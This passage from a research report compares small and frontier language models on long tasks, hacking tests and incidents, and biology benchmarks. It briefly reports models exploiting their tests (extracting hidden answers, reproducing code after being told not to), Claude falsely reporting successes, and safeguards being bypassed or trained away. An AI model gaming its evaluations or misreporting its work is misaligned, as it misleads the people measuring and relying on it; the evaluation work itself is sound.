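An agent that could tell when it was likely to fail a task could hand the task to a stronger model. Suvarna and colleagues asked each model to estimate its chance of success from the task description alone, and all of them were overconfident. On the easier set, the average estimate was too high by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder set, the figures were 15, 24 and 41. For one task about a login system, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

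The researchers also calculated the Brier score, the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, with success counting as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. The small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40 on the easier set, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by predicting a 50% chance of success every time. GLM-5.2 scored 0.21, but always predicting its actual average success rate would have scored about 0.20, so even the large model's predictions did little to distinguish the tasks it would complete from those it would fail.

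#### How far the results reach

All three models failed in much the same ways. They repeated steps that had already failed, ignored explicit instructions or checked their work badly, and the small models did so more often. This fits the view that small models are less reliable at the same skills rather than lacking a separate skill that long tasks require, although another AI model classified the failures.

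GLM-5.2 was the only large model in the comparison, and CAISI's tests showed that it trails the frontier. The best systems on the public Terminal-Bench 2.1 ranking reach 87.4%. The gap between 9-billion-parameter models and the frontier is therefore larger than the gap in this comparison. The gap may be much smaller for the best models that fit on one graphics card. Qwen reported 73.0 on Terminal-Bench for Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model with three times as many parameters, although its test conditions were probably different.

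The judges could only read logs, some shortened to fit. A judge that could run its own tests on the finished work might do much better, but nobody knows whether small or large models would gain more from running tests.

Results also depend on the harness, the software that passes commands and results between the model and the computer. In a separate comparison of four harnesses on the easier set, Qwen3.5-9B scored from 25.0% to 43.1%. Tmax-9B did worst in the harness where GLM-5.2 did best, perhaps because that harness required a complicated output format. With each model in its best harness, GLM-5.2 led Tmax-9B by 26.5 points. The 17.7-point gap in the main experiment relies on a GLM-5.2 score equal to its lowest average in this comparison, so that gap may well be too small.

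### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. Its contractors, professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security. METR then runs a model on the same tasks several times and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon has even odds of completing a task that takes a skilled newcomer to the project two hours, though the model usually finishes much faster than a person would.

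METR has published very little on small models. Its list of measurements up to May 2026 contains no recent open-weight model with fewer than 30 billion parameters. The closest in size are Qwen models with 72 billion parameters and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. METR tries to cover notable releases but has limited capacity, and when it changed its tasks in January 2026, it left out some models because they had been far from the frontier at release. That makes sense for tracking the frontier, but it leaves the models that people can run at home without the best-known measure of long-task ability.

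The table shows horizons that METR published in June 2025, in minutes.

| Model | Release | Open-weight | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 5 | 1.0 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | No | 22 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | Yes | 5 | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (second version) | October 2024 | No | 29 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | Yes | 27 | 4.3 |
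| o4-mini | April 2025 | No | 78 | 15.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | No | 92 | 20.4 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | Yes | 31 | 3.8 |

Qwen2.5-72B had about the same time horizon as the first GPT-4, which was 18 months older. The updated R1 had a third of o3's time horizon, despite coming out a month later. The margins of error are wide (13 to 64 minutes for the updated R1), and METR spent only about one working day per model trying to improve the Qwen and DeepSeek models' performance, less than it had spent on some others. Better software around the models might have raised their results.

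Of the models in the table, OpenAI's o4-mini comes closest to being a smaller version of a frontier model. Its horizon was 16% shorter than o3's, a difference well within the margin of error. This is weak evidence about compression, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of either model or whether it distilled o4-mini from a larger one. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the cheaper model in a family will be bad at long tasks.

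The horizons also provide a check on the compounding arithmetic. If the number of steps grew in line with human time and every step carried the same risk of failure, a model's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. In the table, it is between 12% and 22% of the 50% horizon, so length is evidently only part of what makes a task hard. METR's results for GPT-5 also suggest this. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

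#### Short tests and long tasks

Short tests sometimes roughly predicted performance on long tasks. DeepSeek's R1 matched o1-preview on several benchmarks and had a similar time horizon (27 minutes against o1-preview's 22). But METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) also reports results on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, where R1 was only comparable to the older GPT-4o and worse than all the other frontier models.

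Later open-weight models seem to have been further behind on long tasks than on short ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the best of them three months behind the frontier on its general index. The next month, METR measured a horizon of just under an hour for Kimi K2 Thinking, a new open-weight model from Moonshot AI. That was about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model more than eight months older. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released two weeks after Kimi, reached 173 minutes on the same tasks. Part of the difference between the Epoch AI and METR results comes from the method, because Epoch AI's matching rule tends to produce short lags. AISI's cyber security tests provide a cleaner comparison because the same testers measured both kinds of task. GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks, but only like the older Opus 4.5 on longer simulated attacks.

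One objection is that open models could make up the difference by trying each task more often. *louismegatron's Shortform* calculates from METR's older data that Chinese open-weight models could match the leading American models of the time by running each task twice, and would still be cheaper. This counts a task as solved if either attempt works, but as the command-line experiment showed, somebody still has to recognise which attempt worked.

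Frontier models' time horizons have grown considerably since METR last measured an open-weight model. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a larger set of tasks, puts Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes. Its successor, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours, according to the essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Qwen3.8-27B beat Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro, but there seems to be no published horizon for it, so it would be a guess to infer from that score that it could do the same 12-hour tasks.

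#### How exact the horizons are

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on METR's 228 tasks and found that the time a task takes people is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for the models than tasks that take 30 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the open models in the table have horizons between 2 and 30 minutes, so the fivefold difference between Qwen2.5-72B and R1 exaggerates the difference in ability. The difference in ability between Kimi K2 Thinking and models with horizons of several hours is larger than the ratio of their horizons suggests.

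The estimates for the strongest models are also the least certain. METR has human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks it expects to take eight hours or more, and uses estimates for the rest. It considers results above 16 hours unreliable on this set of tasks. Correcting one mistake in the statistical model lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late November, found that a systematic error in the human times could shift all horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error probably wouldn't change the models' ranking much.

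Cheating is a newer problem. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made more attempts to exploit its tests than any public model it had run with the same standard software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The model's horizon depends heavily on whether such runs count as failures. METR had also found attempts by the DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025, but in far fewer than one run in 50 for any of them, and no attempt earned full marks. If stronger models are better at cheating, careless scoring will exaggerate their lead over small ones on long tasks.

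METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, unlike most work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest tests, which include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models kept improving quickly on tasks where a program can check the answer, but when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. On such work, a small model may match frontier models simply because neither can do it yet.

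### Small models as parts of an agent

Many agents don't need one model that can work alone for hours. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) argue that most of the requests an agent sends to its language model are fairly simple, and that developers waste money by sending them all to one large general model. They outline a procedure for moving such requests to small models. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) also recommends small models as the default for calling tools and producing output in a fixed format, with large models kept for the hardest cases, such as complex reasoning, safety-critical judgement and combining information from very long texts.

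This claim is about individual requests, and the evidence on long tasks doesn't refute it. Suppose an insurer's agent extracts the date and amount from each of 1,000 claim forms. An error on one form doesn't affect the other 999, and ordinary software can reject a date that doesn't exist. METR makes the same distinction, saying that solving 1,000 one-hour problems isn't a 1,000-hour task. Sinha and colleagues' results offer some support for the claim. Their models lasted longer when given only the most recent turns, because the context then contained fewer old mistakes. An agent that sends a small model short, separate requests has much the same advantage.

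But Belcak and colleagues' argument gives no reason to think that a small model could plan and complete a long project alone. It also isn't safe to assume that a small model can carry out any plan a larger one has written, since Sinha and colleagues supplied the plan and the smaller models still failed sooner. The survey's arrangement also needs a way to decide when a case is too hard for the small model. The two 9-billion-parameter models would be poor at this because they predicted their own success so badly. A developer would do better to test the finished work or have a larger model check it.

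Because of the same division of labour, a short time horizon is only partly reassuring. A person who can plan a harmful project may need help only with separate pieces of it, such as writing a script or translating a message, and can check each piece before going on. For that person, a small model's skill at individual steps matters more than how long it can work alone. A novice who wants the model to do the whole job depends much more on its ability to keep going, detect its mistakes and recover from them, and that is where the small models in these tests were weakest.

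## Cyber security tests and incidents

Attacking a computer system takes several skills. The attacker has to find a vulnerability, a flaw in a program that an outsider can misuse, and then build an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. Breaking into a company's network usually also requires moving from one machine to the next while keeping track of the plan. A model can be good at one of these skills and poor at another. Much of the disagreement about how dangerous cheaper models are comes from testing one skill and drawing conclusions about the others.

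### AISLE's challenge to Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations, citing the model's hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it offered them up to $100 million in usage credits to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic reported that Mythos had found thousands of zero-days (vulnerabilities unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and browsers. One was a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, for which the model also built a working exploit by itself. Another, in OpenBSD, was 27 years old and harder to spot.

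AISLE, a company in Prague, sells an AI system that finds and fixes vulnerabilities, so it had a commercial reason to dispute that this work needed a restricted model. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, published the company's tests in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. AISLE extracted the flawed function (a short section of a program that does one job) from FreeBSD, told eight cheaper models what it was for and which input came from the network, and asked them to look for vulnerabilities. Each model answered once, without tools, and all eight found the flaw. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, uses 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

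The OpenBSD flaw was much harder because a model has to notice several small problems and see how they combine. Only GPT-OSS-120b worked out the full chain of reasoning, and Kimi K2 worked out part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, called the OpenBSD code robust.

A reader then pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a vulnerability when he gave it the repaired FreeBSD code. Fort called this a fair test and ran the original and repaired code through seven of the models, mostly three times each. The models found the original flaw every time, but they also reported a nonexistent flaw in 13 of 19 runs on the repaired code. The table lists the models by size, with AISLE's own grades for the OpenBSD answers.

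| Model | Parameters (billions) | Repaired FreeBSD code judged safe | OpenBSD reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 20 | 0 of 3 runs | C |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 | 0 of 1 | B+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 | 2 of 3 | F |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 120 | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 | 0 of 3 | B− |
| Kimi K2 | about 1,000 | 0 of 3 | A− |
| Codestral 2508 | not stated | 1 of 3 | D |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | not stated | not retested | C+ |

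Fort describes the models as small and cheap, but R1 and Kimi K2 are neither small nor easy to run at home. GPT-OSS-120b, which did best, needs about 60 GB at 4 bits per parameter. That is too much for a gaming card, though a laptop with 128 GB of memory could hold it. GPT-OSS-20b, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 32B fit on one gaming card. None of these three recovered the full OpenBSD reasoning or was right about the repaired code every time.

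False alarms matter because most code is sound. If a program has 10,000 functions and ten of them contain a serious flaw, a model that catches all ten but also flags 20% of the sound functions produces about 2,000 false alarms, so roughly one report in 200 is real. If it flags only 1% of the sound functions, one report in 11 is real, and a person could check them all in reasonable time. The repaired FreeBSD function is unusually hard to judge because it looks almost the same as the flawed one, so the models' false-alarm rate on ordinary code is probably well below 13 in 19. But Fort himself says that a flood of bad reports ended the bug bounty of curl, a widely used program for transferring data.

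AISLE also tested models on a short piece of harmless code that looks vulnerable. GPT-OSS-20b correctly classified it as safe, but most of the Anthropic and OpenAI models didn't. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were right in every trial, while Gemma 4 31B was wrong. AISLE first ran this test in May 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 has since passed it. Fort saw a near-reversal of the usual link between size and ability, which seems too much to conclude from one exercise.

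### The model or the system around it

Fort concludes more broadly that the advantage in this field lies in the system, not the model. He splits the work into stages: searching a large body of code for places worth a closer look, spotting a flaw there, filtering out false alarms, writing a repair and, for an attacker, building an exploit. If good software handles the searching and filtering, a cheap model may be enough to spot the flaw, and its user can afford to run it over everything instead of guessing where to look. Anthropic's own setup similarly ranked a project's files by how promising they seemed, ran many copies of Mythos on them and filtered the results.

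Critics replied that AISLE had done the hardest part itself by giving the models the functions that contained the flaws, instead of having them search hundreds of thousands of files. AISLE had also given hints. Its question about the OpenBSD code mentioned the kind of arithmetic that contained the error. Semgrep, a company that makes code-scanning tools, tried the task without such hints. It gave several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the files that contained the two flaws and asked them to find vulnerabilities. No model found either flaw, and they mostly failed even when Semgrep told them which function to examine. These models were stronger than most of AISLE's eight and had tools, so AISLE's hints probably explain much of the perfect score on FreeBSD in its test.

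Critics also objected that spotting a flaw isn't an attack. AISLE asked the models how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, after telling them which of the system's protections wouldn't block an attack. Most gave plausible plans, but nobody tried them. No model found Mythos's solution to the hardest step, though some proposed alternatives. Fort concedes this and thinks the ability to invent such a solution is probably what sets models like Mythos apart. He also calls his results an upper limit on what the models would find in a fully automatic search.

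AISLE answered the objection about chosen code by arguing that a well-built system narrows the search itself, so the model does end up with a short, relevant piece of code and some context. The company later built such a search and found the FreeBSD flaw again with cheap models such as GPT-5.4 nano. It didn't report finding the OpenBSD flaw that way.

In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort then used the public record to claim that AISLE's system matches Mythos at finding zero-days, but not at building exploits. In OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, AISLE found 20 of the 23 zero-days disclosed in three releases between September 2025 and April 2026. The April release credited AISLE with five and Anthropic with one, which AISLE had reported 63 days earlier. Each company found three in FreeBSD, and AISLE found its three after the flaws Anthropic had showcased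 had been fixed. When someone ran Mythos on curl, only one of the five problems it reported was a real vulnerability, and a minor one. AISLE says its own system then found six more in the repaired version.

The maintainers of these projects confirmed the flaws, so this is much better evidence than a test on isolated code. But Fort doesn't say which model found which flaw, and AISLE has used a range of models, including Anthropic's. The tallies also leave out how much time and money each company spent on each project. They show that a specialised system built on widely available models can find real flaws that Mythos had missed or never looked for, but not that the system would work with a 20-billion-parameter model.

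Experience with Firefox suggests that the model and the system around it both matter. Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 and attributed 271 of them to Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives two main reasons for the change over a few months: the models had become much more capable, and Mozilla had become much better at steering them, running them at scale and filtering out the noise.

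### Finding flaws and exploiting them

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and treated the two skills separately. For exploits, it merged about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models equal, partly because several testers had an early version of Mythos, weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received, and partly because both models scored near the maximum on the older tests.

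The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also brought a surge of spending, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. Epoch AI counted AISLE's results and the curl scan as evidence that models were already good at finding flaws before Mythos. It thought the practical advantage of Mythos was fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

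Epoch AI attributes the fewer false alarms partly to Mythos' skill at building exploits, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. This weakens the case for Fort's division of the work, since a model that can't build exploits has to leave the checking to other software or to people. Training may also link the skills of finding and exploiting flaws. According to a summary by Tabbit, the Chinese developer Z.ai expected practice at finding vulnerabilities to make GLM-5.3 better only at finding them, but its ability to exploit them also grew, and faster than the company expected.

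### How far open-weight models trail

In its July 2026 study, AISI measured both separate skills and whole attacks. To test separate skills, it gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. Eighteen of the tasks suited someone with a technical background and little cyber experience, and eight would usually need an expert with more than ten years in the field. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as the best closed models released four months before it. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

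The long test, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the cyber frontier even when it was new. V4-Pro therefore looked more than seven months behind on the long test, compared with five months on short tasks.

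Small differences in reliability that compound over many steps would produce this pattern, but AISI doesn't claim to have found the cause. GLM-5.2 kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It may have lacked the specific skill for the next step or been unable to follow a long plan, and the number of completed steps doesn't show which. AISI also regards the long test as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks. These had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success in them wouldn't guarantee success against a well-protected company. However, AISI made no special effort to maximise the open models' performance and thinks its results slightly underestimate them.

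The models' prices differ widely, which complicates the ranking. A run of 100 million tokens on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. One Opus run therefore costs as much as about 70 V4-Pro runs. The extra runs would help an attacker only if V4-Pro occasionally gets past the difficult step.

AISI found a lag of 4 to 7 months, shorter than the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open models during most of 2025. But it warned that open models might not repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* had found that Mythos made its largest gains on multi-step attacks and smaller gains on short puzzles.

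Z.ai's GLM-5.3, announced in August 2026, was the first test of that warning. In October, Epoch AI found GLM-5.3 to be 6 to 7 months behind on its cyber index. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that CAISI estimated the gap at about four months. The table lists these figures beside AISI's.

| Tester | Model | Test | Lag in months |
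|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 32-step simulated attack | almost 7 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | 5 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 32-step simulated attack | more than 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Its own cyber assessment | about 4 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 |

The choice of tests probably explains some of the difference between the two estimates for GLM-5.3. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, where a model gets a description of a known flaw and has to make the program crash, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can turn a flaw into a full attack. Tabbit's summary gives GLM-5.3 54.4% on that test, GPT-5.6 Sol 76.5% and Claude Mythos 5 78%. Epoch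 AI judged CyberGym to be practically saturated in June, so close scores on it are weak evidence that models are equally capable. Most of the tests in Epoch AI's index measure exploit building, where the gap is still wide.

Other comparisons depend heavily on which closed model they use. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that chance could easily explain. That would put GLM-5.3 level with a model about five months older. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate test that was not identical. Irregular also saw GLM-5.3 reach right answers by reproducing code from memory after being told not to. Counting only successes would therefore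 overrate the model, as with the contaminated benchmarks described earlier.

### Results for small models

All these lags are for models far too large to run on a gaming computer. Even GLM-5.3 Flash, which is smaller than GLM-5.3, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Its weights would take up 160 GB at 4 bits per parameter.

The main published cyber results for small models come from the three that AISLE tested, based on single answers about code that AISLE had picked out. A security researcher known as LiveOverflow compared small and large models at finding zero-days and reported that small ones could find the same flaws if he ran them several times. He didn't count their false alarms, the weakness that AISLE's retest exposed. No model that fits on one gaming card seems to have a published result on The Last Ones or a similar simulated network, and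 Qwen3.8-27B seems to have none on any dangerous cyber task.

The general lag can fill this gap only roughly. On Epoch AI's general index, the best small models of spring 2026 were about 12 months behind. If the same held for cyber attacks, a small model released now would be about as capable as the frontier models of late 2025, which is also where AISI placed GLM-5.2 on the long test. This estimate could be much too high, because small models did worst on long tasks with many chances to go wrong. It could also be too low for a specialised model. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.3 more than doubled that within a few months, after Z.ai had trained it on cyber tasks. A developer could train a small model in the same way without raising its general scores much, so anyone looking only at those scores would miss the improvement.

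A small model may already be useful to an expert, who can do the searching and checking that AISLE leaves to its software. An evaluation that tests only whether the model enables a novice to complete a whole attack would miss this.

### Turning published fixes into attacks

A model six months behind the frontier can still be capable enough to do harm. When the developers of an open-source program fix a flaw, the fix often becomes public before users receive the update. During this period, called the patch gap, anyone who can work out the flaw from the fix can attack people who still have the old version. Working out the flaw used to take considerable expertise.

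*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox. The Epoch AI researchers gave the model up to 48 hours and only the information available when each version came out. For each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, it produced a web page that could take a file from a visitor's computer. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and neither Z.ai nor any other company that hosted the model blocked the work.

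The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including building a realistic test environment and running preliminary experiments. An attacker starting from nothing would also have to pay for some of this, though a group that attacked every new version could spread the cost. The six successes also weren't independent, because the attacks on the most recent versions all relied on the same additional, unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed it in the 27 October version after hearing from the researchers, which should make the next attack harder. Ament and colleagues spent about another $100,000 on Google's Chrome, but GLM-5.3 failed there. They don't take that as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better prompts or stronger open models.

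Closed models could do this earlier. In June, Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes, according to Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*. That rate isn't directly comparable with GLM-5.3's six out of six, because GLM-5.3 could choose among all the fixes in a new version and needed only enough of them for one attack. Anthropic could keep Mythos from people it didn't trust. That protection was gone once a downloadable model could build such exploits, although GLM-5.3 was still months behind the best closed models.

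A lag measured in months indicates when a model may pass a given level of difficulty, but the harm depends on what a model can attack at that level. GLM-5.3 was capable enough to break into Firefox, which has about 200 million users. A frontier model might find the flaw faster or also break into Chrome, but it makes no difference to Firefox users whether the attacker's model is the best in the world or the tenth best.

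Nobody has published the same experiment with a small model. If small models took a year to match Mythos Preview, they would do so around April 2027, but that one-year estimate comes from a general index and could easily be off by several months. The attack on Firefox also required the model to diagnose crashes, drop failed approaches and combine several flaws over many hours, the kind of work small models have done badly. Defenders can use the delay, and Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and getting them to users sooner. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, which is still slower than GLM-5.3's 12 to 48 hours.

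### Models in real attacks

The evidence about real attacks is much thinner than the test results, and most of it comes from companies that can see only the misuse of their own models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to automate most of an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. Claude sometimes reported successes that hadn't happened, so the attackers had to check its work. Fox notes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also counts semi-autonomous attacks by state-level groups as real incidents. The previous edition had discussed AI cyber attacks largely as a possibility.

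At least one real operation used a model small enough to fit on a gaming graphics card. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware that sent requests to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, and ran the commands the model wrote on infected computers. The team linked the malware to a Russian state hacking group with moderate confidence. The attackers used a hosted copy of the model rather than running it themselves, and an ordinary script could have produced the same commands. A month later the security company ESET reported ransomware that used GPT-OSS-20b, but it turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University. Both cases fit the view that small models can already handle single steps of an attack, though neither involved a small model planning one.

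Attackers are also interested in the large open models. Hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them, a consultant at the security company GuidePoint told Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple methods that failed against Anthropic's own protected models. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but GLM-5.3 also refused none of the attack tasks in Irregular's tests.

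Even so, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its release. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, credits this observation to the researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks it weakens the case for banning open models. It is some evidence against the most alarming forecasts, in which attacks would follow within weeks. But a month is a short time to prepare, discover and investigate an intrusion, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. No company has a record if the model ran on the attacker's own machine. The published cases therefore probably overstate the share of attacks that use closed or hosted models, and the bias is greatest for small models because they are the easiest to run privately.

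Defenders use open models as well. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its chief executive argues that a system that stops one attack can protect against millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which a hospital can't do. If a hospital isn't allowed to send its code or records to an outside company, a small model on its own computers could still be the most capable security tool available, provided someone there has time to sort real flaws from false alarms.

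## Biology and chemistry tests

Evaluators can test a model's hacking ability by letting it attack a practice network, but they can't responsibly test whether it can help build a biological weapon by having it try. They instead measure what the model knows, whether it can solve laboratory problems on paper, and how much it helps people with harmless experiments. Nearly all the public evidence on small models comes from tests of knowledge.

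### From knowledge questions to practical problems

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions written by experts in biosecurity, cyber security and chemistry. To avoid including dangerous information, the questions cover knowledge that leads up to it, is closely related to it or forms one part of it. A high score shows that a model has this background knowledge, but not that it could use it. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

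The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is closer to laboratory practice. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, its 322 questions test the know-how that people need to work in a virology laboratory. In the stricter format, each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and a model must select all the true ones and no false ones. If a question has six statements, a model that judges each one correctly 90% of the time has a 53% chance of getting the question right (0.9 to the sixth power), while a model that is correct 80% of the time has a 26% chance. A small model that knows only slightly less than a large one can therefore fall much further behind on the VCT than on WMDP.

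Models also do worse when they have to explain a problem in their own words. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the 120b and several large models all beat a strong expert score of 63% on multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, which people usually acquire by doing the work. But when they had to say how to fix a faulty laboratory procedure, they all scored below the median of 19 PhD scientists (42%). The two tests use different questions, so the format may not be the only reason for the lower scores.

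*ABC-Bench* (2026) is an agent test in which a model uses programming tools to complete biological design tasks. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open models, including the company's own Beam, which has 501 billion parameters. Beam ranked first on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory work, but eleventh on both ABC-Bench tasks. On one of them it averaged 27.9% per attempt and 51.6% when only the best of three attempts counted, so it often found a reasonable solution but did not do so reliably. These rankings are uncertain because each task had only ten cases and the top five models on the question test were within one percentage point of each other. Still, a developer who looked only at the question test would not have expected Beam's weaker agent results.

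A low score can also reflect refusal rather than a lack of knowledge. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained the model to stop refusing and to use web search and biological data better. It then scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. Removing the refusals did not lower its GPQA score.

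### How many facts a model can store

A model that answers from memory can use only the facts stored in its parameters. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on controlled sets of facts and estimated that a model can store at most 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The limit was the same when they stored each parameter in 8 bits.

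For a model with 27 billion parameters and one with 750 billion, the limits are:

- 27 billion × 2 = 54 billion bits, or about 7 GB of facts
- 750 billion × 2 = 1,500 billion bits, or about 188 GB of facts

The large model can store 28 times as much information. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter, which raises both models' storage limits but leaves the ratio unchanged.

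Dangerous knowledge could still fit in a small model. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 14 billion bits, the limit for a 7-billion-parameter model, is more than the content of English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. A 27-billion-parameter model has almost four times that capacity, which is probably plenty for the specialist literature on viruses. But a general-purpose model has to learn everything else as well, and it must be trained on a fact many times to memorise it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data. A laboratory trick mentioned in three papers is therefore more likely to be missing from a small model than the structure of DNA. A developer could add such details to a small model by training it on them repeatedly.

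Extreme compression lowers the limit further, because a file can't hold more bits of information than it has bits. PrismML's smallest 27-billion-parameter model takes up 3.9 GB, or about 31 billion bits. If the original held its full 54 billion bits of facts, the compressed version would have to lose more than 40% of them. Real models may hold much less than their limit, and no one seems to have published biology scores for a model before and after this kind of compression.

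### Scores by size

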